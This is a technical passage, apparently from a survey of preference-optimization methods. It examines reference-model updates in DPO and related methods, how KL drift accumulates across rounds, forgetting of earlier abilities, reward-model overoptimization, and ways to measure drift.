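With soft updates, the reference is on average only (1 − α)/α steps behind the policy, or two thirds of a step at α = 0.6, one of the paper's main settings. Margins hardly change in that time, so the weights stay near 0.5 for the whole run. The gradient for each pair is then about −(β/2)·∇Δ_θ, the gradient of a loss that decreases linearly with the margin. The reference no longer slows training on any pair. β only scales the gradient, and Adam largely cancels that scaling.

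TRL's default schedule for synchronizing the reference combines the weight of a soft update with the interval of a hard one.

Cached reference outputs become outdated when the reference changes, so the reference model has to keep running throughout training. Updating the reference added 3% to 4% to the training time, compared with DPO that also ran a live reference.

### The vanishing-curvature argument

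Gorbatovski and colleagues justify the updates by the shape of the loss surface. With s = −βm, the matrix of second derivatives of the DPO loss is

∇²L = E[ σ(s)·∇²s + σ(s)(1 − σ(s))·∇s∇sᵀ ].

At the start of training, the two coefficients are 0.5 and 0.25. With β = 0.1, both drop to about 0.01 once a pair's margin has grown by 46 nats, so the loss surface is nearly flat. Preferred answers often lose probability early in DPO, and Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that the flat surface then makes this drop hard to reverse. Replacing the reference restores the curvature.

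However, the restored gradient has the same direction as before. It widens the gap between the two answers without specifically raising the preferred one, so it could just as well continue the decline. The argument also fits IPO less well. IPO's loss is the squared distance between m and a target of 1/(2β), and part of its curvature never fades, yet IPO gained the most from reference updates. A simpler explanation is that each replacement sets IPO's target 1/(2β) above the current margin, a distance of 50 nats at β = 0.01.

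A toy experiment supports the hypothesis. Gorbatovski and colleagues fine-tuned a tiny recurrent network on three of nine possible sequences, then trained it for 200 passes over a single preference pair. Over 100 random seeds, DPO moved some probability to sequences outside the pair. Both kinds of TR-DPO made those sequences less likely and the preferred one more likely.

Another comparison used Pythia 2.8B, with β chosen so that both methods ended at about the same KL from the SFT model. TR-DPO kept higher probabilities for both the preferred and rejected answers in the preference data, and GPT-4 rated its new answers higher. This is consistent with TR-DPO moving less probability to unfamiliar text, but the evidence is indirect because any single long response has very little probability.

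### Whether a KL penalty comes to dominate the loss

Another common argument for replacing the reference is that a KL penalty keeps growing as the policy moves away from it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* applies this to DPO and warns that the penalty eventually dominates the loss. But the DPO loss has no separate penalty, and a pair contributes less to the loss as its margin rises above the reference's. The loss grows only if the margin falls below the reference's, and the gradient then pushes the margin back up.

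*Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) similarly attributes large log-ratios and noisy gradients to a stale reference, although DPO's gradient shrinks when a pair's margin rises far above the reference's. The explanation in *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) fits this behavior better. Its training introduces harder pairs in stages, and earlier stages may already have raised a late pair's margin so far above the reference's that the pair contributes little to the gradient.

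The claim about a growing penalty does fit reinforcement learning with an explicit KL term. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a long run in which coding scores suddenly dropped, and others in which progress stalled while the KL jumped. The remedy was to reset both the reference and the optimizer's stored averages, so it is unclear which reset helped.

### Results of TR-DPO

The largest gains came from Llama 3 8B trained on UltraFeedback. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent.

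| Starting model and loss | Fixed reference | Soft updates, α = 0.8 | Hard updates, τ = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT, DPO | 18.2 | 27.3 | 27.7 |
| After SFT, IPO | 14.4 | 29.5 | 28.1 |
| Instruct, DPO | 40.3 | 43.5 | 42.8 |
| Instruct, IPO | 35.6 | 43.6 | 42.6 |

Gorbatovski and colleagues took the fixed-reference scores from Meng and colleagues, whose setup they copied.

The best update schedule varied a good deal. On dialogue data with Pythia 2.8B, TR-DPO won 42% of comparisons against DPO and lost 34%, as judged by GPT-4, when the reference changed every 512 steps. When it changed every 64 steps, TR-DPO won 30% and lost 51%. On Llama 3, an interval of 32 steps worked well. Intervals below 16 steps and α = 0.9 made training unstable.

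Some of these results are hard to attribute to the reference. With soft updates, the AlpacaEval 2 score of the Llama 3 SFT model rose from 17.2% at α = 0.1 to 27.3% at α = 0.8, even though the reference was already only nine steps behind on average at α = 0.1. For summarization with Pythia 6.9B, the reported improvement of 8.4 points is the difference between 49.4% wins and 41.0% losses, with a standard error of about 4 points for 500 comparisons. The listed settings also imply about 573 training steps, so the reference changed only once, 61 steps before the end, when the learning rate had dropped to about an eighth of its peak.

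Replacing the reference had almost no benefit in a later test. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained four models to summarize forum posts. They also tried reference replacement in GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several responses to each prompt and compares their rewards. The table shows the percentage of summaries that a separate reward model rated above reference summaries.

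| Model | DPO | TR-DPO | GRPO | GRPO with replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 45.9 | 45.5 | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.0 | 66.6 | 68.5 | 76.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 48.5 | 49.7 | 54.1 | 70.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 71.6 | 73.4 | 82.5 | 82.0 |

Replacing the reference improved GRPO by 8 to 16 points on three of the four models. Ackermann and colleagues attribute this to training settling in flatter regions, where the learned reward model is more accurate. They speculate that DPO gains less because it has no separate reward model. In their experiments on general instructions, replacement was no better overall than a fixed KL penalty, even for GRPO.

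### How the replacements add up

Suppose training reaches the exact optimum in each round, the reward stays the same, and the result becomes the next reference. The formula for the optimal policy then gives

π₁ ∝ π₀ · exp(r/β),

π₂ ∝ π₁ · exp(r/β) ∝ π₀ · exp(2r/β),

and after k rounds

π_k ∝ π₀ · exp(k·r/β).

A single run against the original reference with the coefficient β/k has the same optimum as k rounds at β with the reference replaced after each round. Ten rounds at β = 0.1 therefore allow as much drift as one at β = 0.01.

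If judges prefer one response to another 75% of the time, their rewards differ by ln 3, or about 1.10, under the Bradley–Terry model. With β = 0.1, each completed round adds 1.10/0.1, or about 11 nats, to the margin.

| Completed rounds | Total gain in margin | Change in the ratio of the two probabilities | Equivalent β for one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 nats | × 59,000 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 33 nats | × 2 × 10¹⁴ | 0.033 |
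| 10 | 110 nats | × 5 × 10⁴⁷ | 0.01 |

The judges still prefer the better response 75% of the time. With a fixed reference, that preference implies a moderate, finite gain for the better response. Repeatedly replacing the reference counts the same preference again in every round, so the other response's probability eventually approaches zero.

Limiting how far each round moves the policy does not limit how far it moves in total. The earlier example had three responses with reference probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Ten rounds at β = 5 turn these probabilities into 7%, 27% and 66%, the same as one run at β = 0.5. Each round moves the policy at most 0.013 nats of reverse KL from the previous round's policy, and the ten steps sum to 0.11 nats. Yet the KL from the original reference is 1.06 nats, almost ten times that sum, because the steps all go in the same direction.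 *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* replaces the reference whenever the estimated KL passes a threshold. This method has the same limitation because it does not restrict the number of replacements.

With exact solutions, the total has a ceiling. As k grows, the policy approaches the original reference restricted to its highest-reward responses, and the KL approaches −log of the probability that the reference gave those responses, which in the example is −log 0.1, or 2.3 nats. The ceiling is equally low in a maths task where every correct answer earns the same reward and the model is already right 10% of the time. It can be hundreds of nats if every wording earns a different reward and the best one is extremely rare.

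Unlike reference-free training, exact rounds also preserve the original probability ratio between two responses with equal rewards, however many times the reference is replaced. A correct answer in the wrong language therefore stays as rare as it was relative to one in the right language. But errors in the learned reward accumulate. If every round has the same slight bias towards long answers, enough to give them a 55% preference over short ones, the log-ratio of long to short answers grows by 2 nats per round at β = 0.1, or 20 nats after ten rounds.

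### Unfinished rounds and new data

In practice, the reference is usually replaced before a round is complete. Each round then adds only the gain made up to that point, so the number of replacements alone is a poor measure of drift. The Llama 3 runs with τ = 32 had about 478 steps, enough for 14 replacements, but 32 steps may be far too few to gain 11 nats on a typical pair.

Replacing the reference makes the margin grow faster even when a round ends before the margin reaches its optimum, because replacement keeps the gradient weights high. Under plain gradient descent with β = 0.1, and with everything but the weight constant, a pair that gets a new reference after every 11 nats of margin growth reaches 44 nats in about a seventh of the steps it would need with a fixed reference. When the dataset holds a single label for a pair, the pair's margin has no finite optimum, so no round ever finishes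 and the margin keeps growing until training ends.

Collecting new responses in each round does not restore the limit on drift from the original model. If judges with the same preferences label the new pairs every time, the target is still π_k ∝ π₀ · exp(k·r/β). Unlike reused pairs, new labels can correct errors on responses that the policy has only recently begun to write. They also slow training once the policy's answers are about equally good, because the judges' votes then split evenly. But this slowdown comes when the policy stops improving by the judges' standard, however far it has moved from the original model. New data alone do not remove the anchor to that model, since online DPO with a fixed reference keeps the original target at β.

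### Coverage collapse under a fixed reference

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest theoretical case for replacing the reference. It studies training on rewards and measures coverage as the average number of samples needed to obtain one of the best responses to a prompt. If a model writes a best response one time in six, its coverage number is 6, and lower is better.

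Ordinary policy-gradient training can make this number much worse while the average reward rises. The size of a response's update depends on its current probability. If each response has its own adjustable score, one exact gradient step changes that score in proportion to

π(y) · ( r(y) − J ),

where J is the average reward. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 17%, a good one has a reward of 0.95 and a probability of 50%, and many worthless responses share the rest. J is then 0.645, so the best response's score rises at a rate of 0.06 and the good one's at 0.15. The average rise, weighted by probability, is 0.087. Since the best response's score rises less than that, its probability falls.

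Huang and colleagues prove that this can become severe. For every target error ε up to 1/64, they construct a problem with one prompt, rewards of at most 1 and a base model that writes the best response at least one time in six. They train with REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, using exact gradients. As ε shrinks, the coverage number the policy reaches before settling within ε of the highest possible reward grows exponentially in 1/√ε, and the number of training steps grows at least as fast. Sampling the base model repeatedly and keeping the best response would need only a handful of samples.

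The theorem holds for a KL penalty of any strength towards the base model. Training can end within ε of the best reward only if the penalty coefficient β is at most about ε. With β = 0.01, a response that has become e¹⁰ times rarer than under the base model receives a bonus of only 0.1, and its update is still multiplied by its tiny probability. The penalty does little to restore coverage until most of it is gone.

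Frequent replacement permits a much stronger penalty, since each round needs to make only a small improvement. The second theorem concerns T such rounds. If each new policy comes close enough to the exact optimum for its round, the final policy's reward falls short of the best possible by at most

β · log(2C) / T,

where C is the base model's coverage number. For most prompts, every policy along the way also gives the best responses at least half the probability that the base model gave them. With C = 6, β = 1 and 100 rounds, the shortfall is at most 0.025.

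The "close enough" condition is strict. In this example, each round must end within about 5 × 10⁻⁸ nats of its optimum, and the coverage guarantee applies to at least 79% of prompts. Huang and colleagues note that developers commonly take one to four gradient steps per round.

They also analyse complete algorithms, including simplified versions of PPO and GRPO, and find that the steps and samples required grow only polynomially in C and 1/ε. These results mostly assume that the model adjusts a single layer on top of fixed features, with a reward that is linear in those features, and that each response is one indivisible choice. The collapse theorem is a worst-case result, so it shows that collapse can happen but doesn't establish how often. The guarantees apply only to the reward used in training, so they offer no protection if that reward is wrong or omits abilities the developer wants to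 keep.

### Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*, show how much a fixed reference can cost in practice. Their method, GGPO, samples eight responses to each prompt and gives each an adjusted reward,

R = r − β log( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ).

At the optimum of the KL-penalized objective, R is the same for every response to a prompt. The loss measures how far the sampled responses are from this condition:

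L = β · log( average of exp(R/β) ) − average of R.

The loss is zero when all eight adjusted rewards are equal, and positive otherwise. The eight responses may come from a slightly older policy, and the loss needs no importance weights to correct for that.

Zhang and Zhang trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on maths problems for 8,000 steps with β = 0.01, using an automatic checker that gave a reward of 1 or 0. They compared GGPO with GRPO and with AGRO, which minimizes the variance of the same adjusted rewards. The table shows average percentage accuracy on five maths benchmarks.

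| Method | Fixed reference | New reference every 320 steps | New reference every 160 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 42.6 | 42.5 | 42.4 |
| AGRO | 41.5 | 43.9 | 45.1 |
| GGPO | 33.0 | 45.0 | 46.6 |

GGPO scored 13.6 points lower with a fixed reference than with a refreshed one. The fixed-reference run used only one random seed, but the refreshed run with that seed scored 46.6, the same as the refreshed average over three seeds. With a refreshed reference, GGPO improved more slowly than the other methods at first and overtook them later in training. Its coverage also seems to have widened: it solved 73.9% of the problems at least once in 32 attempts, compared with 62.7% for the base model.

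Replacing the reference seems to have helped by making training more effective, since the extra drift it allows at the optimum cannot explain the gain. Bai, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization*, show that with rewards of 0 and 1, each round, if solved exactly, adds 1/β to the log-odds of a correct answer. At β = 0.01 that is 100, enough to take a prompt from 1% success to near certainty in one round. So the fixed-reference run already had an almost perfect optimum, but it did not come close to reaching it. Ackermann and colleagues saw the same in GRPO on Pythia 1B, where no fixed-reference penalty they tried, however weak, matched repeated replacement.

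The form of GGPO's gradient suggests why. Among correct responses to the same prompt, it gives more weight to those whose probability has grown less since the reference was last set. If the reference stays fixed for a long time, these differences in growth may reach many nats. A difference of 5 nats makes one response's weight 148 times the other's, so one correct response could get nearly all the weight.

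### What carries over to preference pairs

GGPO and the theorems of Huang and colleagues use numerical rewards for newly sampled responses. The β/k rule also applies to DPO, which is derived from the same objective, but the case for better learning is less direct for DPO.

Coverage collapse occurs because policy-gradient updates shrink with a response's probability. DPO on stored pairs does not have this factor, so a preferred answer that has become rare still receives a full update as long as its margin has not grown. Online DPO with a fixed reference could plausibly suffer the same collapse, because it samples its pairs from the policy and will seldom include a response that the policy has almost stopped producing. Huang and colleagues argue that it is prone to collapse because a version of it has the same optimum as the penalized objective, but their theorem does not establish this, since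 two methods can reach the same optimum by different paths.

Of the methods with a proved guarantee, a variant of Rebel is the closest to DPO. It samples two responses from the current reference, fits the difference between their log-ratios to the difference between their rewards, and then replaces the reference. It needs a reward for each response, not just a preference between the two, and new samples in every round. TR-DPO uses neither, so the guarantee does not cover it.

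*Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives more direct evidence, from DPO on pairs the model itself generated. The model DS-R1-8B scored 50 with a frozen reference. Replacing the reference every 2,000 steps raised the score to 68, every 1,000 or 500 steps to 71, and every 200 steps to 73. SimPO, which has no reference, scored 75. The paper attributes the trend to DPO's gradient weight shrinking during training and each replacement restoring it.

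This trend also suggests that frequent replacement gives up the reference's slowing effect on training, because DPO approaches a method without that effect as the interval shrinks. In a separate measurement in the same paper, divergence from the reference grew 214-fold under SimPO and 2.6-fold under DPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues likewise found that their methods scored best at a larger KL divergence from the SFT model. They regard this as harmless if quality improves, but that judgement depends on what the quality tests measure.

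### Keeping both references

A recent reference keeps the training signal strong, but comparing the policy with it shows only how far the policy has moved since the last replacement. Measuring the distance from the base model, or from the checkpoint where preference training began, requires that older model. Adding up the KL values from each round doesn't give the same result; in the three-response example, the sum would be 0.11 nats instead of 1.06. At a minimum, developers can save the old checkpoint to measure this distance.

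They can also include both models in the objective:

maximize E_π[ r ] − β · KL(π‖π_t) − β₀ · KL(π‖π₀),

where π_t is the recent reference and π₀ the original one. By the same steps as in the derivation for a single reference, the best policy for the next round is

π_{t+1} ∝ ( π_t^β · π₀^β₀ · exp(r) )^(1/(β+β₀)).

If π_t ∝ π₀ · exp(a_t·r), the next multiplier is a_{t+1} = (β·a_t + 1)/(β + β₀). Over repeated rounds, the multiplier converges to 1/β₀, so the policy converges to the optimum of a single run against the original reference with coefficient β₀. For the pair on which judges split 75% to 25%, β = 0.1 and β₀ = 0.01 give the following gains.

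| Completed rounds | Recent reference only | Both references |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 nats | 10 nats |
| 10 | 110 nats | 68 nats |
| 50 | 549 nats | 109 nats |
| No limit | No limit | 110 nats |

The corresponding loss for a preference pair is

L = −log σ( (β + β₀)·Δ_θ − β·Δ_t − β₀·Δ₀ ),

where Δ_t and Δ₀ are the margins under the two references. Right after a replacement, the pair's weight is σ(−β₀ · total gain) instead of 0.5, so the slowdown no longer starts afresh. A cache can supply Δ₀ but not Δ_t.

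This loss still acts only on the stored pairs. To limit drift on other responses, developers would need a KL penalty towards π₀ on new samples, as in Hybrid Preference Optimization, and would have to run both reference models during training. They also have to choose β₀. A large value limits improvement as well as drift, and the collapse theorem shows why a fixed penalty must be weak for the policy to come close to the highest reward. The recent reference can still stabilize each step when the penalty towards π₀ is weak.

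*Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2025) considers a second reference of this kind for image generators, but instead replaces the reference periodically and limits how far each new one may diverge from the initial pretrained model. The policy can then move some way beyond the reference, which remains a competent image generator.

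## Whether distance from the base model predicts lost abilities

A saved copy of the original model lets developers measure how far training has moved the policy, but not whether the move did any harm. If a trained model opens every answer with a greeting that the original used once in a million answers, then continues as the original would have after that greeting, the reverse KL is 13.8 nats on every prompt, yet the answers may be as good as before. A model can also lose an ability while its average KL stays small. If 1% of prompts are in Welsh and training has made the model answer them in English, the KL might be 5 nats on those prompts and zero on all others, which averages to only 0.05 nats.

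In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) trained an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model on legal data. Its score for multilingual robustness fell by 16.4%, but this loss did not show up on two common benchmarks. Its scores rose by 0.4% on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test, and by 0.7% on IFEval. Across seven models, instruction fine-tuning did the most damage. DPO did less, although it used about twice as many examples, and it partly restored lost abilities when it followed fine-tuning.

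A small KL does limit the possible loss. If each answer gets a score between 0 and 1, the average score on a prompt can change by at most √(KL/2), so a KL of 0.02 nats on every prompt limits the change to 10 percentage points. Yamamoto and Kawahara used the same limit, and *TMS* (2026) proves a version that is looser by a factor of two. The bound applies to gains as well as losses, so it can rule out a large loss but cannot predict one.

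The prompts also have to test the old ability. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning usually computes its KL penalty on prompts from the new task. Such a penalty prevents forgetting only if the new data are close enough to the old.

### KL on the new task as a predictor

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that the forward KL from the base model, measured on the new task's prompts, predicted how much a model lost elsewhere. Developers cannot list every prompt on which a model might get worse, and this result means they may not need to. The paper uses "base model" for whatever model the fine-tuning started from. In the language experiments this was Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct, which had already been through substantial post-training.

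They trained this model on maths, chemistry questions or tool use, with either SFT or GRPO, in dozens of configurations. A fourth experiment trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. Six benchmarks measured what the language model lost: HellaSwag and Winogrande (common sense), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MMLU (knowledge), IFEval (following instructions) and HumanEval (programming). At the same accuracy on the new task, the GRPO models kept nearly all their earlier scores, while the SFT models lost a good deal, most of all after maths training. Larger models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, did no better under SFT.

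Shenfeld and colleagues used a small image network to compare many possible predictors of lost abilities. They first trained it to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones and to recognize items of clothing, then trained it further on the digits alone and tracked its accuracy on clothing. For the digit task, the network outputs a digit, and any digit of the right parity counts as correct, so many different output distributions achieve perfect accuracy.

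A quadratic curve in forward KL had an R² of 0.96, accounting for 96% of the variation in forgetting across SFT and reinforcement learning runs. Reverse KL had an R² of 0.93, while measures of change in the network's weights or internal activations reached at most 0.58. For the language models, the forward KL curve had an R² of 0.71, and Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the remaining variation to noise in their estimates. Some correlation is expected because longer training moves a model further and gives it more time to forget, but longer training also moves the weights further, and weight change predicted forgetting much less well.

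One experiment went beyond correlation by controlling the label distribution used for SFT. For each digit image, it used the distribution closest to the starting network's among all those that are always correct. Suppose the digit is even and the network gives each of the five even labels 16% and each of the five odd labels 4%. The closest correct distribution gives each even label 20%, at a reverse KL of 0.22 nats. Labelling every even digit "0" is just as correct but has a reverse KL of 1.83 nats. SFT on the closest distribution caused even less forgetting than GRPO. SFT on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning caused about as much forgetting as the reinforcement learning had. In this toy task, forgetting therefore depended on which distribution the network learned, not on whether it was trained with SFT or reinforcement learning.

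Shenfeld and colleagues also give a proof of why reinforcement learning stays close to the base model. If every reward is 0 or 1, discarding a policy's wrong answers gives the always-correct policy with the lowest reverse KL from the original policy. Repeated policy-gradient steps converge to the nearest always-correct policy, but only under conditions that neural networks do not generally meet.

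### The SimPO comparison

Unlike SFT, reinforcement learning trains on answers from the current policy and learns from wrong answers as well as right ones. Either or both of these differences might explain the result. Shenfeld and colleagues separated the two by comparing four methods on the chemistry questions.

| Source of the answers | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
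| The current policy | REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 | GRPO |
| Other models, stored in advance | SFT | SimPO |

SimPO's preferred answers were the ones SFT used, which GPT-4o had written. The rejected answers were wrong ones from an external model. The loss was

L = −log σ( log π_θ(y_w|x) − log π_θ(y_l|x) − 1 ),

which is SimPO without length normalization, with β and γ both set to 1.

At equal accuracy on the chemistry questions, SimPO had moved further from the starting model than GRPO and REINFORCE and had lost more on the other benchmarks. SimPO behaved much like SFT, and REINFORCE behaved much like GRPO. The researchers conclude that fresh data protected the earlier abilities, rather than learning from wrong answers.

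This comparison does not isolate the effect of the missing reference, because none of the four methods had one. GRPO stayed close to the starting model even without a KL penalty, so a reference cannot explain the difference between it and SimPO. The two methods also differ in both the source of the answers and the loss. Isolating the effect of the reference would require training on the same stored pairs with DPO and with a version of DPO that leaves out Δ_ref.

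The result is also weak evidence about SimPO as practitioners normally use it, because the learning rates in these runs were high. The lowest was 10⁻⁵, ten times the rate used to train Meng and colleagues' Llama 3 model, which lost 21 points in school maths.

### Fresh data or a KL penalty

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) tested the role of fresh data more directly. The study trained Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, MMLU questions or Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an equation using given numbers. It measured the average drop in scores across the other tasks, a maths benchmark and two safety datasets. For Llama 3.1 8B trained on MMLU questions, SFT on a larger model's answers raised the MMLU score by 11.1 points but lowered the average score on the other tests by 38.5 points. GRPO raised the MMLU score by 14.6 points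 with no average drop on the other tests.

When Chen and colleagues removed GRPO's usual KL penalty, the balance between gains and losses stayed about the same in every case except when Llama models were trained on instruction following, so the penalty doesn't seem to explain GRPO's advantage in the other cases. REINFORCE, which doesn't compare rewards within a group as GRPO does, also forgot little. It often learned less too, but this can hardly explain the gap in the MMLU example, where it gained 8.6 points and lost nothing elsewhere.

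Forgetting also depended on how recently the model had written the answers. SFT on correct answers that the model wrote before training still caused severe forgetting. When the Qwen models instead wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data, SFT matched or exceeded the accuracy of training on the larger model's answers, with little or no forgetting.

After their experiment with corrected maths answers, Lin and Han instead emphasised that the reference-based reward retains knowledge and that data close to the model's own are not enough. They present this as a challenge to both earlier papers, but Shenfeld and colleagues themselves recommend keeping KL small, and the experiments varied different things.

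| Experiment | Held fixed | Varied | Effect on forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, penalty | Algorithm and fresh answers | KL penalty | Small, with one exception |
| Chen and colleagues, new answers | SFT loss and starting model | How often the model wrote new answers | Large |
| Lin and Han | Stored corrected answers | The loss, and also the learning rate | A few points |
| Shenfeld and colleagues, SimPO | Task and starting model | Source of the answers and the loss | Large |

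The first and third results are compatible. With fresh answers, each update mostly adjusts what the model already writes, so a penalty has little to correct. Plain fine-tuning on stored answers doesn't limit updates in this way, so a loss that slows down early may help. Lin and Han also confirm part of the other side's evidence. When they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on its own correct answers, IFEval fell from 83.0 to 81.5 and the Connect4 score fell from 10.9 to 3.1.

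Reinforcement learning can also cause forgetting. In Lin and Han's GRPO run, IFEval fell to 81.2 and Connect4 to 7.7. Chen and colleagues ran a simulation that represented old and new behaviour as two bell curves, and reinforcement learning began to cause forgetting once the new task was far from anything the starting policy did. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes two forms of forgetting, in which a model either stops producing the old behaviour or produces it in an altered form. Both can lower a benchmark score.

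### Where KL fails as a predictor

Chen and colleagues also checked whether forward KL on the new task predicted forgetting in their own runs. Each entry below gives the KL in nats, then the average points lost on other tasks.

| Model and new task | GRPO | SFT on the starting model's answers | SFT on a larger model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, instructions | 2.6; 1.6 | 52.4; 6.9 | 61.1; 26.2 |
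| Llama 1B, MMLU | 4.1; 0.3 | 39.3; 34.6 | 48.4; 28.9 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 70.6; −0.6 | 796.7; 25.3 | 1,254.7; 24.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B, instructions | 1.5; 0.6 | 25.0; 3.0 | 47.8; 6.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | 0.4; 0.5 | 3.0; 14.0 | 9.2; 11.9 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 34.9; 0.9 | 896.1; 19.5 | 846.6; 29.5 |

GRPO has the lowest KL and the smallest loss in every row, as Shenfeld and colleagues would predict. Between the two kinds of SFT, however, the run with the larger KL lost less in four of the six rows. KL predicts loss even less well across tasks. Llama lost nothing at 70.6 nats on Countdown, while Qwen lost 14 points at 3 nats on MMLU. Differences in response length may explain part of this, because KL adds up over tokens. Over all models, methods and tasks, the correlation between KL and loss was 0.52, which gives a linear fit an R² of 0.27.

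In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) used the average KL per token, which largely removes the effect of length. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct on synthetic news articles or biomedical documents, and compared the KL on those texts with losses in instruction following and maths. For the news articles, all four correlations were positive, from 0.22 to 0.54. For the biomedical documents, three of the four were negative, down to −0.55. Each correlation rests on only six training methods, so even the largest could be due to chance. These results don't support using KL to choose between methods, though they don't rule out a link.

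Adding a KL penalty to the fine-tuning did not reliably help either. After training on the news articles, Qwen's IFEval score fell from 80.7 to 65.8 without the penalty and to 69.8 with it. Llama's fell from 85.3 to 68.1 without it and to 64.9 with it.

Padmanabhan and colleagues also found that fine-tuning most damaged the abilities that earlier post-training had most improved. The correlation between the earlier gain and the later loss was at least 0.83 for three models and 0.56 for a fourth, Qwen3-8B. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, Qwen3-8B scored 56.5 after pretraining and 47.4 after post-training. Fine-tuning on news articles raised the score to 53.9. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning returns a model towards its pretrained behaviour. They compared scores, not output distributions, but if they are right, a model can lose instruction following while moving closer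 to its pretrained version, and a developer who tracked only the distance from that version would see an improvement.

### Overoptimization in preference training

Moving too far from the base model can also make a model worse at the task it is being trained for. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied this in RLHF, using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained a second reward model on the gold model's labels, optimized against it, and tracked the gold score. Optimizing too hard against an imperfect reward model can lower that score.

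In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found a similar rise and fall in methods without a separate reward model. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize forum posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC (a variant with a hinge loss) at seven values of β. As the KL from the reference grew, the win rate against the dataset's own summaries, as judged by GPT-4, first rose and then fell. With a small β, the best checkpoint came after only a quarter of one pass through the data, and the KL kept growing after that.

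They fitted the win rates with a formula from Gao and colleagues,

R = d · ( a − b · log d ), with d = √KL,

where a and b are constants. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = exp(a/b − 1). If R is the gain over the starting model, the whole gain has gone at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL. A quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the data do not single out this formula.

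The constants also depend on the model and the loss. At the same β, the smallest model reached a much higher KL than the larger ones and began to get worse almost immediately. The largest model hardly got worse with IPO. Within a given model size, neither the training loss nor the share of pairs ranked correctly was clearly related to the win rate, so KL was more informative than the usual training logs.

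Rafailov and colleagues repeated the analysis with an approximate forward KL, calculated from how much the probability of preferred answers in held-out data had fallen. As this KL grew, the win rate again rose and then fell. So summaries improved when the preferred answers lost some probability, and got worse only when the loss was larger.

How a model reaches a given KL also matters. In the dialogue experiments by Gorbatovski and colleagues, DPO and TR-DPO scored about the same at a low KL from the SFT model. As the KL grew, DPO's ratings began to fall while TR-DPO's kept rising to a higher peak. IPO with and without reference updates differed in the same way. A KL limit that suits DPO may therefore stop TR-DPO too early, although the ratings came from only 150 provocative prompts.

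## How drift can be detected

A limit on KL divergence works only if developers can measure the divergence during training. The measurements they can make depend on what they saved before training started.

| What the developers kept | What they can measure | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Cached log-probabilities of the stored responses | The change in each stored response, and forward KL if the reference wrote the responses | New behaviour outside the dataset |
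| The reference checkpoint | Reverse KL on any prompts | Changes too rare to appear in the samples |
| Neither | Likelihood of fixed text, benchmark scores and counts of particular behaviours, if earlier results exist | Anything the tests do not cover |

### Changes in the stored responses

With a cache, developers can compare each stored response's current log-probability with its log-probability under the reference. They should track preferred and rejected responses separately. In the example with three possible responses, policies A and B gained the same margin, but only B made the preferred response less likely.

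| Policy | Change in preferred response | Change in rejected response | Gain in margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.41 nats | −0.98 nats | 1.39 nats |
| B | −2.30 nats | −3.69 nats | 1.39 nats |

Like the margin, the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranks correctly can look normal even when the model has drifted. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* reports that at β = 0.005, where Tulu 2's output had broken down, the implicit reward ranked 75.0% of validation pairs correctly, compared with 77.3% at β = 0.1.

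A fall in the preferred response's log-probability is a reason to read the model's output, but the size of the fall does not measure how much harm training has done. In single-prompt experiments by Razin and colleagues, the log-probability of "Yes" fell by about 3.5 nats as probability moved to harmless variants of the word. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", "Sure" fell by only about 0.9 nats, but "No" and "Never" were among the words that became more likely.

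If the reference wrote the stored responses, the average of log(reference/policy) over them estimates forward KL. In the example, this average is 0.19 nats for A and 2.40 for B. B's is high because B has almost stopped writing two of the three responses. The third response, which B writes 94% of the time, lowers B's average by 0.22 nats, because only responses that have become less likely raise forward KL.

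The stored responses must also be representative of what the reference policy generates. If developers draw five responses and keep only the best and worst, as Meng and colleagues did for SimPO, the average gives too much weight to extreme responses.

If a different policy μ wrote the responses, the same average estimates

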